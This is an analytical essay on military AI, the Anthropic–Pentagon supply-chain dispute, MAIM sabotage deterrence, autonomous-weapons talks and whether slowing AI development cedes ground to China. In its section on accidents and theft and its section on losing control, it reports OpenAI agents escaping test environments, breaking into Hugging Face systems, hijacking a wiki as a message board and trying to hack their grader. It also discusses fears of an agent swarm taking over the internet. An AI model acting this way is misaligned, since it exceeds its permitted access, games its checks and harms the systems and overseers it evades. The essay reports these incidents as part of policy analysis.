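Hegseth's memo also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. This led to a dispute with Anthropic. The military had been using Claude since 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

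On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion. Anthropic refused. Within a week, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade defence contractors to do any business with it. Hegseth also declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label for products that might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business.

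The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere. Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Press reports link this episode to the January raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

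Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| Measure | What the courts decided |
|---|---|
| Supply-chain label under a 2018 law on procurement security | The appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September, by two votes to one. |
| Supply-chain label under a narrower law | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck it down on 27 August. |
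| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Lin blocked it. |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it. |

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and called the government's evidence "slim". The appeals court thought Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but reasoned that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

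Katsas's argument is strongest when a military wants to deploy new models quickly. If the Pentagon replaces its models within 30 days of each release, it has to trust its supplier every time, whether that is Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. It would have little reason to worry about how Anthropic trained the next Claude if it were content to keep an old copy.

In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate subversion, not for a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. The label therefore makes caution riskier for every supplier, and its harm could outweigh the benefit of the customers Anthropic gained by refusing. Some OpenAI and Google employees nonetheless filed a brief on Anthropic's side, according to the docket in the Civil Rights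 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in November, and the label under the 2018 law remained in force.

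The dispute is strong evidence that the American military won't let a supplier insist on human checks. It is weak evidence that the military has removed those checks, because refusing a contractual ban on autonomous weapons is different from deploying them.

### What is known about China's army

China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and the army's drone experiments with DeepSeek's models fit that expectation. Much less is publicly known about how reliable such systems are or how the army weighs reliability against speed.

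China has supported only mild limits on autonomous weapons in diplomacy. At UN talks on these weapons in 2018, it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once started, killed indiscriminately and kept learning on their own. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by accepting the ban.

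AI Frontiers points out that the Chinese government can require a developer's help at any time, so a Chinese developer could hardly have a public quarrel with the army like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. As a result, American officials mostly have to guess what their Chinese counterparts have decided, while Chinese officials can read Hegseth's memo and the American court rulings. If the Americans guess cautiously, they will assume that China is moving fast.

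### Is this an arms race?

Hegseth's memo refers to an "AI arms race". Scholars generally use "arms race" more narrowly, for rivals building up their military spending or forces against each other unusually fast. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not meet this definition because armies were spending too little on it. He cited an estimate that AI research took up less than 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He also thought AI was more like electricity or computers than like a weapon. Still, he worried that competing armies would rush unsafe systems into service.

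American spending has probably grown since then. The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI in the 2025 financial year and $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026. The second figure includes the drones and boats themselves, so the two don't show a sevenfold increase. The $13.4 billion was only about 1.4 per cent of the Pentagon's request for that year. China publishes no comparable figure, so nobody outside its government can tell whether the two countries are increasing their spending in response to each other.

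On these numbers, "arms race" was still a poor description in 2026. But military budgets may be a poor measure of the competition, because an army can get much better AI from private investment without spending much more itself. Britain had to pay for its own battleships before the First World War, whereas Hegseth plans to benefit from the "hundreds of billions" that private companies are investing in AI.

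Two militaries can also rush to deploy AI without being in an arms race, if each cares more about being first than about whether its systems work. Hegseth's memo is good evidence that the United States has this priority, and there is no equally direct evidence about China.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that feared a rival's breakthrough could try to sabotage the rival's project instead of hurrying its own. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of such sabotage to keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which the prospect of retaliation deters nuclear war. A power that expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance should be deterred from making one.

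Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain the reasoning in more detail:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals. It might dominate them completely, even if they had nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use the AI peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of it.
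3. The likeliest way to get there is an "intelligence recursion", or recursive self-improvement without human help, which could make a small lead overwhelming.
4. Rivals can stop such a project. Its data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of chips is easy to disrupt.
5. States will therefore threaten sabotage, beginning with covert steps such as cyberattacks and ending, if necessary, with missiles.

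Hendrycks and Khoja think states will make these threats whether or not anyone recommends it. To make the threats less dangerous, they advise states to tell each other what would provoke an attack, agree on ways to inspect each other's data centres, and avoid fortifying their projects in ways that look like a major escalation.

Arnold objects that governments would often misjudge how close a rival was. They can watch chips and data centres, but R1 owed much to better algorithms, which are harder to see. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, has published a similar doubt about whether governments would recognise the last step before superintelligence.

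Even good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose a rival has a 1 in 20 chance of being close to a breakthrough, and that spies detect nine out of ten real cases but also raise the alarm in one out of ten harmless ones. Only about a third of alarms would be correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve that information. They are partly right, but a government that has prepared an attack and persuaded its public that sabotage is legitimate will probably be more likely to attack by mistake.

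Critics also say that MAIM lacks a clear threshold. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack, by contrast, is an obvious line to cross, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls MAIM's lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit.

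They also propose drawing a line at the point where a huge number of AIs design the next generation entirely on their own. But a blackout is sudden and obvious, while AI companies are automating their research gradually, and a foreign government would struggle to tell when human researchers no longer mattered. Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that such a recursion could finish within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years.

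Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raise a different objection. They argue that a state threatened with sabotage has little reason to stop, because stopping also means losing its project. Suppose the project is worth 100 if it succeeds and costs another 10 to finish, and sabotage works 80 per cent of the time. Carrying on is still worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, which is better than giving up. If the state would lose only the project, sabotage would have to work more than 90 per cent of the time to deter it.

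Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it fails, because the state has to spend heavily on protection. If protection raised the project's cost from 10 to 25 and sabotage still worked 80 per cent of the time, continuing would be worth −5, and the state should stop. But protection would presumably make sabotage less likely to succeed. If the success rate fell to 60 per cent, continuing would be worth 15, and the threat would have made the project harder to stop without making it less attractive.

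How well AI projects are protected also affects how a conflict might escalate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising, but warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. Arnold adds that two frightened powers might each attack early because each expected the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja see a greater danger in a secret, fortified race with no agreed steps between doing nothing and going to war. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike China and Russia, however, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

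### Talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. In October 2026, Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed that they start negotiating a treaty and finish a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that a group of seven countries had wanted a draft a year sooner. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution, and Løvold takes the vote as a sign of broad support for controls.

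The member states met from 16 to 20 November. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but they did not get a mandate to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. Ziegler (2026) criticizes the remaining compromise in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Experts will continue drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether to make them binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) ("No agreement to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons").

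The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most of the others want. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on landmines did in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons without them would leave out the armies that other countries fear most.

Compliance would also be hard to check. An inspector can count drones, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval may depend on a few lines of code, which the owner can change after the inspection.

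In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on one limit, affirming that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify that the other is complying, but each has its own reason to comply, since a mistaken launch by an AI system would bring retaliation.

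## Does slowing down hand victory to a rival?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei calls on AI companies to adopt pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability grows without stopping development. Altman, Hassabis and Musk said the same day that they supported a coordinated slowdown. The next day President Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, 2026).

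Trump's reply is the usual objection to slowing down: if the United States slows and China doesn't, China will win.

### The argument for hurrying

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had put the point more starkly a few days earlier, when he said at an event held by the news site Breitbart that nothing else would matter if China pulled away in AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson objected to a moratorium on much the same grounds. Leavy (2026) called Amodei's plan "a gift to China" in the title of an article in the magazine UnHerd.

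Democrats use the argument too. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". Two law professors who reject the argument quote him in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026).

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, defended light regulation but said that OpenAI and Anthropic were free to slow down by themselves if they really thought their models were dangerous. He called giving up some performance for reliability a good deal, according to 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) ("Whether or not to brake AI, China always gets dragged in"). His position is hard to reconcile with the fear of losing to China, because if slowing down would end the United States' lead, it would do so whether the companies or Congress made the decision. Perhaps Sacks doubted that the companies meant what they said about the danger.

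At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

1. China wants the same prize as the United States, which is the most powerful AI.
2. A lead in AI is decisive, and it lasts.
3. Slowing down would cost the United States its lead.
4. A Chinese victory would be worse than the added danger of hurrying.

Someone who accepts all four can admit that rushing is dangerous and still want to rush. Trump's own version is weaker because he also said people were warning of "things that won't happen", so it fails if one of those things happens.

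### Does China want the same prize?

According to Chan, policymakers in Beijing are not aiming for AGI. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) also think China is mainly trying to put AI to use, and that this matters more than having the best model. They write that China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and that it has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more. These figures show that China is good at automation, though many of the machines probably rely little on the kind of model whose development Amodei wants to slow.

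If that is what Beijing wants, slower progress at the frontier would do little to set the United States back in the competition Beijing cares about. American hospitals could keep installing existing models while Anthropic took longer to develop its next one.

China could build the most capable models first even though its government isn't trying to, because some Chinese developers do seem to want to do so. Beijing could also change its aims after seeing what a more powerful model can do.

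It might instead decide that such a model is a threat. In a post on 6 December, Amodei suggested that China could limit its own AI development because of the danger AI poses to the Communist Party, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He is guessing how the party will see its interests. Klaassen and McDonald mention a survey in which students at elite Chinese universities ranked misaligned AI last among threats to humanity, behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Students don't run the country, but the result gives little reason to expect Beijing to slow down out of fear.

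### How long does a lead last?

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race. Arbel and Tokson reply that the space race had a finish line, the Moon, and AI has none. A country that builds the best model this year has to build a better one next year to stay ahead. They argue that a country could win for good only by using its advantage to cripple its rival permanently, for example by conquering it.

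They also argue that knowledge about AI spreads, and that a leader can speed up its followers just by showing them what is possible. Google published the design of the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1 secret, but the release showed competitors that reasoning models worked. They could then concentrate on that approach, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

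*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) illustrates how fast leads disappear with the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because tests that have become too easy hide part of the gap. Leaks seem to keep followers close behind the leader without letting them catch up.

Some leads have lasted for decades, and Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. These depend on factories, enormous investment and know-how that is hard to write down, whereas ideas about AI spread easily. By this reasoning, the American lead in chips should last much longer than the lead in models. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will have only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity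 in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

The best reason to think a lead in models could be decisive is recursive self-improvement. Suppose AI systems become twice as capable every six months. A company six months ahead then has a system twice as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes its system 64 times as capable. Such a lead might not need to last long, because the leader could use it before the rival caught up.

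Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress will be this fast, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to hold AI back. China may be better placed to supply the electricity. Klaassen and McDonald write that China's electricity demand grew by roughly 600 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with about 130 in the United States. But Amodei says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. Nobody knows how long this will continue, so it is not yet clear whether a lead of a few months would be decisive.

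Even a much better AI might not let one great power dominate another. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear weapons are not connected to networks, so an AI that was very good at hacking could not easily disable them.

### The lead as a time budget

Amodei accepts part of the argument for hurrying. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he thinks democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. If they slow down more than that, China could pull ahead.

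In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the American lead at six to nine months. Suppose the lead is six months and both countries have been advancing at the same speed. If the United States now slows to half speed while China keeps its pace, the lead shrinks by half a month every month, and China catches up after twelve months.

| American speed | When China catches up | American progress by then | Extra time gained |
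|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24 months | 18 months' worth | 6 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 6 months' worth | 6 months |
| 25% | 8 months | 2 months' worth | 6 months |
| 0% (a complete stop) | 6 months | None | 6 months |

The last column is the same in every row. At half speed, for example, American companies take twelve months to make progress that would otherwise have taken six, which gives safety researchers six extra months. A lead therefore provides a fixed amount of extra time, which the leader can use quickly or slowly.

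The leader can slow down for only so long before rivals catch up, so the timing matters. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more useful to study, and next year's may be more useful still, which is a reason for the leader to save some of that time for later.

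Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but a six-month lead allows only half a year. This helps explain why he combines pacing with tighter controls on chips. If the controls slowed China to three-quarters of its present speed, American companies at half speed would stay ahead for 24 months instead of 12, and would gain a year of extra time.

A leader that overestimates its lead will slow down for too long. Suppose American companies think they are nine months ahead when they are really three months ahead, and they plan to run at half speed for 18 months. China catches up after six months, and if the American companies don't notice, they are six months behind by the end. Since recent estimates of the gap differ by about six months, a cautious government would plan to use up only part of its lead and keep measuring the gap.

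### A follower that copies

If Chinese developers get some of their progress by copying American models, they will slow down when those models improve more slowly. The essay *America First* suggests that coordination among American laboratories might then be enough to slow the whole frontier while preserving their lead, though it admits that this is speculation.

Suppose American companies are six months ahead of China, and half of China's progress comes from its own research and half from copying them. If the American companies slow to half speed, China's own research continues as before, but it has only half as much to copy. China's speed falls to 75 per cent, and it needs 24 months to catch up instead of the 12 it would need at full speed. The table shows the results for other shares of copying, with the same American lead and slowdown.

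| Share of China's progress that comes from copying | China's speed | When China catches up | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 25% | 87.5% | 16 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 75% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 62.5% | 48 months | 24 months |
| All | 50% | Never | No limit |

If *c* is the share of China's progress that comes from copying, the extra time is the lead divided by (1 − *c*). The year or two Amodei hopes for is possible without any Chinese cooperation if *c* is between one-half and three-quarters.

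Copying also reduces the benefit of hurrying. If *c* is a half and American companies go 20 per cent faster, China goes 10 per cent faster. After a year the Americans have added only 1.2 months to their lead, instead of the 2.4 months they would have added against a rival that didn't copy them.

The true share is unknown. Anthropic says distillation, smuggled chips and rented American computing power keep Chinese developers close to the frontier. In testimony to the US Senate, it called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States can control (Chhabra, 2025). Chan gives distillation less weight. *America First* proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. This would be very useful, but it is unclear how to do it.

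The share could also change. A Chinese company with less to copy might move its engineers to original research, in which case China would slow down less than the table implies. But a follower has less left to copy as it gets close to the leader, so the last part of catching up may be the slowest.

*America First* also observes that companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress much. That would protect the lead, because rivals need access to a model to distil it. It would do much less for safety if the dangerous models were the ones the companies used internally but didn't release.

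### Chips, accidents and theft

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that American companies could safely give up some of their lead in models because they would still have far more computing power. Parrack puts it at nine times China's, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimates imply. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, but research doesn't speed up by the same factor because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that the American laboratory would do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally good models.

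By that estimate, an American laboratory could draw level with a Chinese one and then keep pace with it at just over half speed. The earlier tables are based on the assumption that both countries advance equally fast at full effort, which roughly fits the steady gap of recent years. But a follower knows what works, an advantage it loses when it catches up. Chinese developers may therefore find it much easier to catch up with American companies than to pass them.

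Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States couldn't. Pooling would help China, but perhaps not enough, because Google alone has more than twice China's share of the world's AI compute. Google does rent some of this to other companies.

Computing power is also useful for running AI. If China's total is 1 unit, the American total is 9. If both countries used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run models for businesses and the military, 17 times China's 0.5. Parrack thinks this would be enough to field several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. That may be too optimistic, since an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed.

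American companies might not lose much time by going more slowly, because haste causes accidents that delay them. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Over the summer of 2026, groups of its AI agents escaped from their test environments, broke into the systems of the model library Hugging Face, and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board. OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity.

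A company that works at full speed but has to stop for three months in a year makes nine months' worth of progress. One that works at 80 per cent of that speed and never has to stop makes 9.6 months' worth. However, a slower pace might not have prevented OpenAI's accidents, and OpenAI's experience doesn't show that every developer would lose as much time.

The risk of theft also weakens the case for hurrying. Chinese spies who copied an American model's weights could erase the American lead immediately. Parrack writes that the leading laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile government and will probably need help. In that case, spending a month on security would be worth more than hurrying to extend a six-month lead to seven.

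All of this assumes that the United States keeps its advantage in chips. It has already approved some sales of H200 chips to China, and a government that wants to control the pace of AI must also be careful about who gets the hardware. Bessent's plans involve a similar conflict. In *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026), he complains that Chinese firms distil closed American models, and urges Congress to support open American ones. Open models might win users away from Chinese developers, but those developers could also download them.

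### Do safety rules help China?

Politicians often cite competition with China to oppose rules that would hardly slow anyone down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* looks at the most discussed American safety bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Among other things, these bills require the biggest companies to publish what their models may and may not do. The article estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. If the higher figure means that American companies advance 2 per cent more slowly, China would need 25 years to close a six-month gap.

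The estimate is rough, and some proposals would have a much larger effect, but it shows why people should say how large a slowdown they mean. Few people are asking the United States to stop alone and indefinitely. Even Pause AI, which campaigns for a complete halt, says it primarily wants an international one that China would also agree to.

Abiri goes further, arguing that well-designed rules often help innovation because companies are more willing to invest when they know what the law requires. Abiri's example is the car industry, where environmental standards helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. Much of the research behind Abiri's argument also concerns environmental rules. One review that Abiri cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is good evidence that rules needn't be ruinous, but weaker evidence that they speed companies up. AI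 developers may also differ from carmakers, because a delay of a few months matters more to them.

Abiri's more important claim is that loosening rules makes a country less secure. In the near term, it removes requirements to label AI-generated content and disclose risks, which makes propaganda and cyberattacks easier. Over a few years, it could let small groups use AI to make biological weapons that once only a handful of governments could build. The protections that could be lost include screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing models for dangerous information. In the longer term, looser rules could lead countries to deploy AI they can't control.

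Most of these dangers don't depend on China's choices. A terrorist who gets help from an unprotected American model threatens Americans whether or not China is ahead. A supporter of deregulation could reply that rules in one country offer little protection if attackers can use a foreign model. With GLM-5.3, attackers had such a model within five months of Mythos Preview, though that is long enough to repair a lot of software.

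Abiri's case is strongest for rules about security and dangerous abilities, and weaker for rules about matters such as biased loan decisions.

### Losing to China or losing control

Amodei, quoted by Bauschard, agrees with Bessent that if China led in AI, America and every other country would be in "grave danger". He argues that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, which American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they kept control, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Anthropic adds in a policy paper that countries that lead in AI can shape the rules for it.

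Bauschard agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's reasoning incomplete. Even with a better model, a country that wants drones still has to obtain the minerals, build the factories and train the troops. Amodei would therefore need to show which ability China would have and why the United States couldn't counter it. This is a fair objection to the military claim, though China's strength in manufacturing makes it less reassuring than Bauschard suggests.

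He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that China's AI would obey China. The charge seems unfair, because Amodei discusses both possibilities. Amodei's claim that American companies are carefully preventing the risks is more doubtful. In the same essay, he describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack the system that graded them, and he says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. He worries that within six to twelve months, such a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

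Whether to slow down depends on how much doing so changes the chance of each disaster. Suppose it raises the chance that China wins by 20 percentage points and lowers the chance of a catastrophic loss of control by 5. Hurrying is then better only if a Chinese victory would be more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. If slowing down raises China's chance by only 5 points, because American companies still have more chips, hurrying is better only if a Chinese victory would be worse than the catastrophe.

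The argument that nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory could also be made about an AI that nobody controls, so it doesn't settle whether to slow down. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the choice depends only on how likely each one is. Arbel and Tokson call racing to superintelligence before anyone can align it "a race toward a brick wall", because whoever gets there first gains nothing.

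Amodei's answer depends on his belief that companies can build AI safely if they take enough care. In November he rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible (Amodei). Someone less confident about safety could share all his worries about China and still want a slowdown longer than America's lead.

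### Race talk that makes itself true

Arbel and Tokson describe the AI race as a belief that can be self-fulfilling. An American official who believes in the race spends more on AI and restricts exports. Chinese officials see this as hostile and respond, which gives the American official better evidence of a race. This is the security dilemma again, except that it can begin with talk.

The chip controls are the clearest example. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips partly because of a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The controls gave China another reason to make its own chips, and American officials now treat that effort as part of the threat. But China already wanted a chip industry, so talk of a race strengthened an existing rivalry.

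Some of the people who spread the idea stood to make money from it. Transformer notes that during an earlier period of such talk, Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022.

Even a proposal to slow down can intensify the rivalry. Amodei's September essay proposed a slowdown but also asked for tighter chip controls, and China's government responded within days, as Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Its foreign ministry called his warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Amodei might reply that without the controls the United States would have no lead, and so no room to slow down. If so, the controls that give American companies time to be careful also make Beijing less willing to join them.

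A very large lead could be more dangerous than a small one. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. In Copeland's theory of war, a declining state has the same reason to act early. Anyone who wants the United States to race to an overwhelming lead would have to explain how it would get through the period just before reaching it.

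Alarming talk doesn't rule out cooperation. About a week after his remarks at the Breitbart event, Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" from AI with China, as Curi and Caputo report in *Scoop* (2026).

### If only some of the premises are true

All four premises need qualifying. China's leading developers want to build powerful models, but its government may care more about using them. The United States would lose its lead in models if it slowed down a lot for a long time, but not if it only adopted modest safety rules. Whether a lead would be decisive depends on how fast AI can improve itself. Nobody has measured the probabilities needed to judge whether a Chinese victory would be worse than the added danger of not slowing down.

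The argument for hurrying works only if all four claims are true. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be only 24 per cent. But they aren't independent. Rapid self-improvement would make a lead more decisive, but it would also give people less time to notice and correct a dangerous AI. Evidence of rapid self-improvement would therefore be the best evidence that the United States must stay ahead, and also evidence that hurrying is dangerous.

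If a lead doesn't last, losing it matters less, because American developers could copy a Chinese breakthrough as Chinese developers copied o1. Copying would be easier if China kept publishing its models' weights. If a lead is decisive but the United States could slow down without losing it, the government should use the spare time for safety and security. And if the Chinese government isn't trying to build the most powerful AI, the United States has little reason to rush, though it has good reason to watch for a change of plan.

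The hardest case is when a lead is decisive and China is close enough behind to overtake the United States if it slows down. Amodei's limit makes sense there if China is at least as likely as the United States to lose control of its AI, or would use its power very badly. In other cases the limit may be too strict. On 6 December he said that the American industry shouldn't pause unless China did too. He called the chance of China joining a global pause "very low", though he thought it was worth trying.

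### What the public thinks

Americans don't trust AI much. Klaassen and McDonald cite the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. They also report that more than half of Americans rate AI's risks to society as high.

These surveys don't show whether Americans accept the argument about China. People can distrust AI and still want their own country to have the best AI, just as they can dislike nuclear weapons and not want their country to give them up first. Pollsters could usefully ask whether the United States should slow down even if China doesn't. Without that last condition, many people would presumably imagine that everyone was slowing down together.

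Distrust could also slow the United States in ways that safety laws would not. ChinaTechNews reports that state lawmakers are introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace as people object to their noise, water use and effect on electricity prices. Warnings about China have evidently not persuaded those lawmakers to accept these problems. Klaassen and McDonald think people will use AI widely only if they trust it, and that building this trust will require independent testing and protection for workers.

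## Attempts to slow down together

A leader can slow down alone only until its rivals catch up. If all the serious competitors agreed to slow by the same amount, none would lose ground, and the slowdown could last as long as everyone kept to the agreement. AI companies and governments discussed this idea repeatedly in the second half of 2026. By early December they had agreed to talk about AI's dangers and to let outsiders inspect some of the companies, but they had not agreed on how fast to develop AI.

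### What a joint slowdown needs

A company that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while its rivals' AI systems stay as dangerous as before. For this reason, the competing laboratories in Gan's model refuse delays they would accept under a common rule.

To slow down together, competitors first need a limit they can measure. They could cap the computing power each developer uses, wait a fixed time between models, or ban models above some level of ability until safeguards improve. Computing power is the easiest to measure, but if developers' methods become twice as efficient in a year, the same cap lets them train a model that would have needed twice the computing power a year earlier. A ban based on ability more directly addresses what people fear, but ability is harder to measure. Testers can't agree whether a DeepSeek model is two months behind or eight, and they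 would also disagree about whether a model had exceeded the limit.

Competitors also need a way to detect cheating, and the closer the race, the sooner they must detect it. Suppose everyone agrees to develop AI at half speed, but one company secretly continues at full speed. It gains half a month on the others every month, so if they find out after four months, it has gained two. A competitor that was six months ahead of it would still lead by four months, but one that was level would now be two months behind.

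Participants in a slowdown also need a way to respond when one of them cheats. The simplest response is for everyone to return to full speed, which requires no court but ends the slowdown. A fine or a sales ban would punish only the cheater, but a government has to impose it.

Finally, companies need legal permission, because competitors who agree among themselves to produce less can break antitrust law.

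### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Musk, who founded xAI the same year. No leading company agreed to the pause. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, but nobody had a way to do so. The limit would also have been hard to apply because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the amount of computation used to train it.

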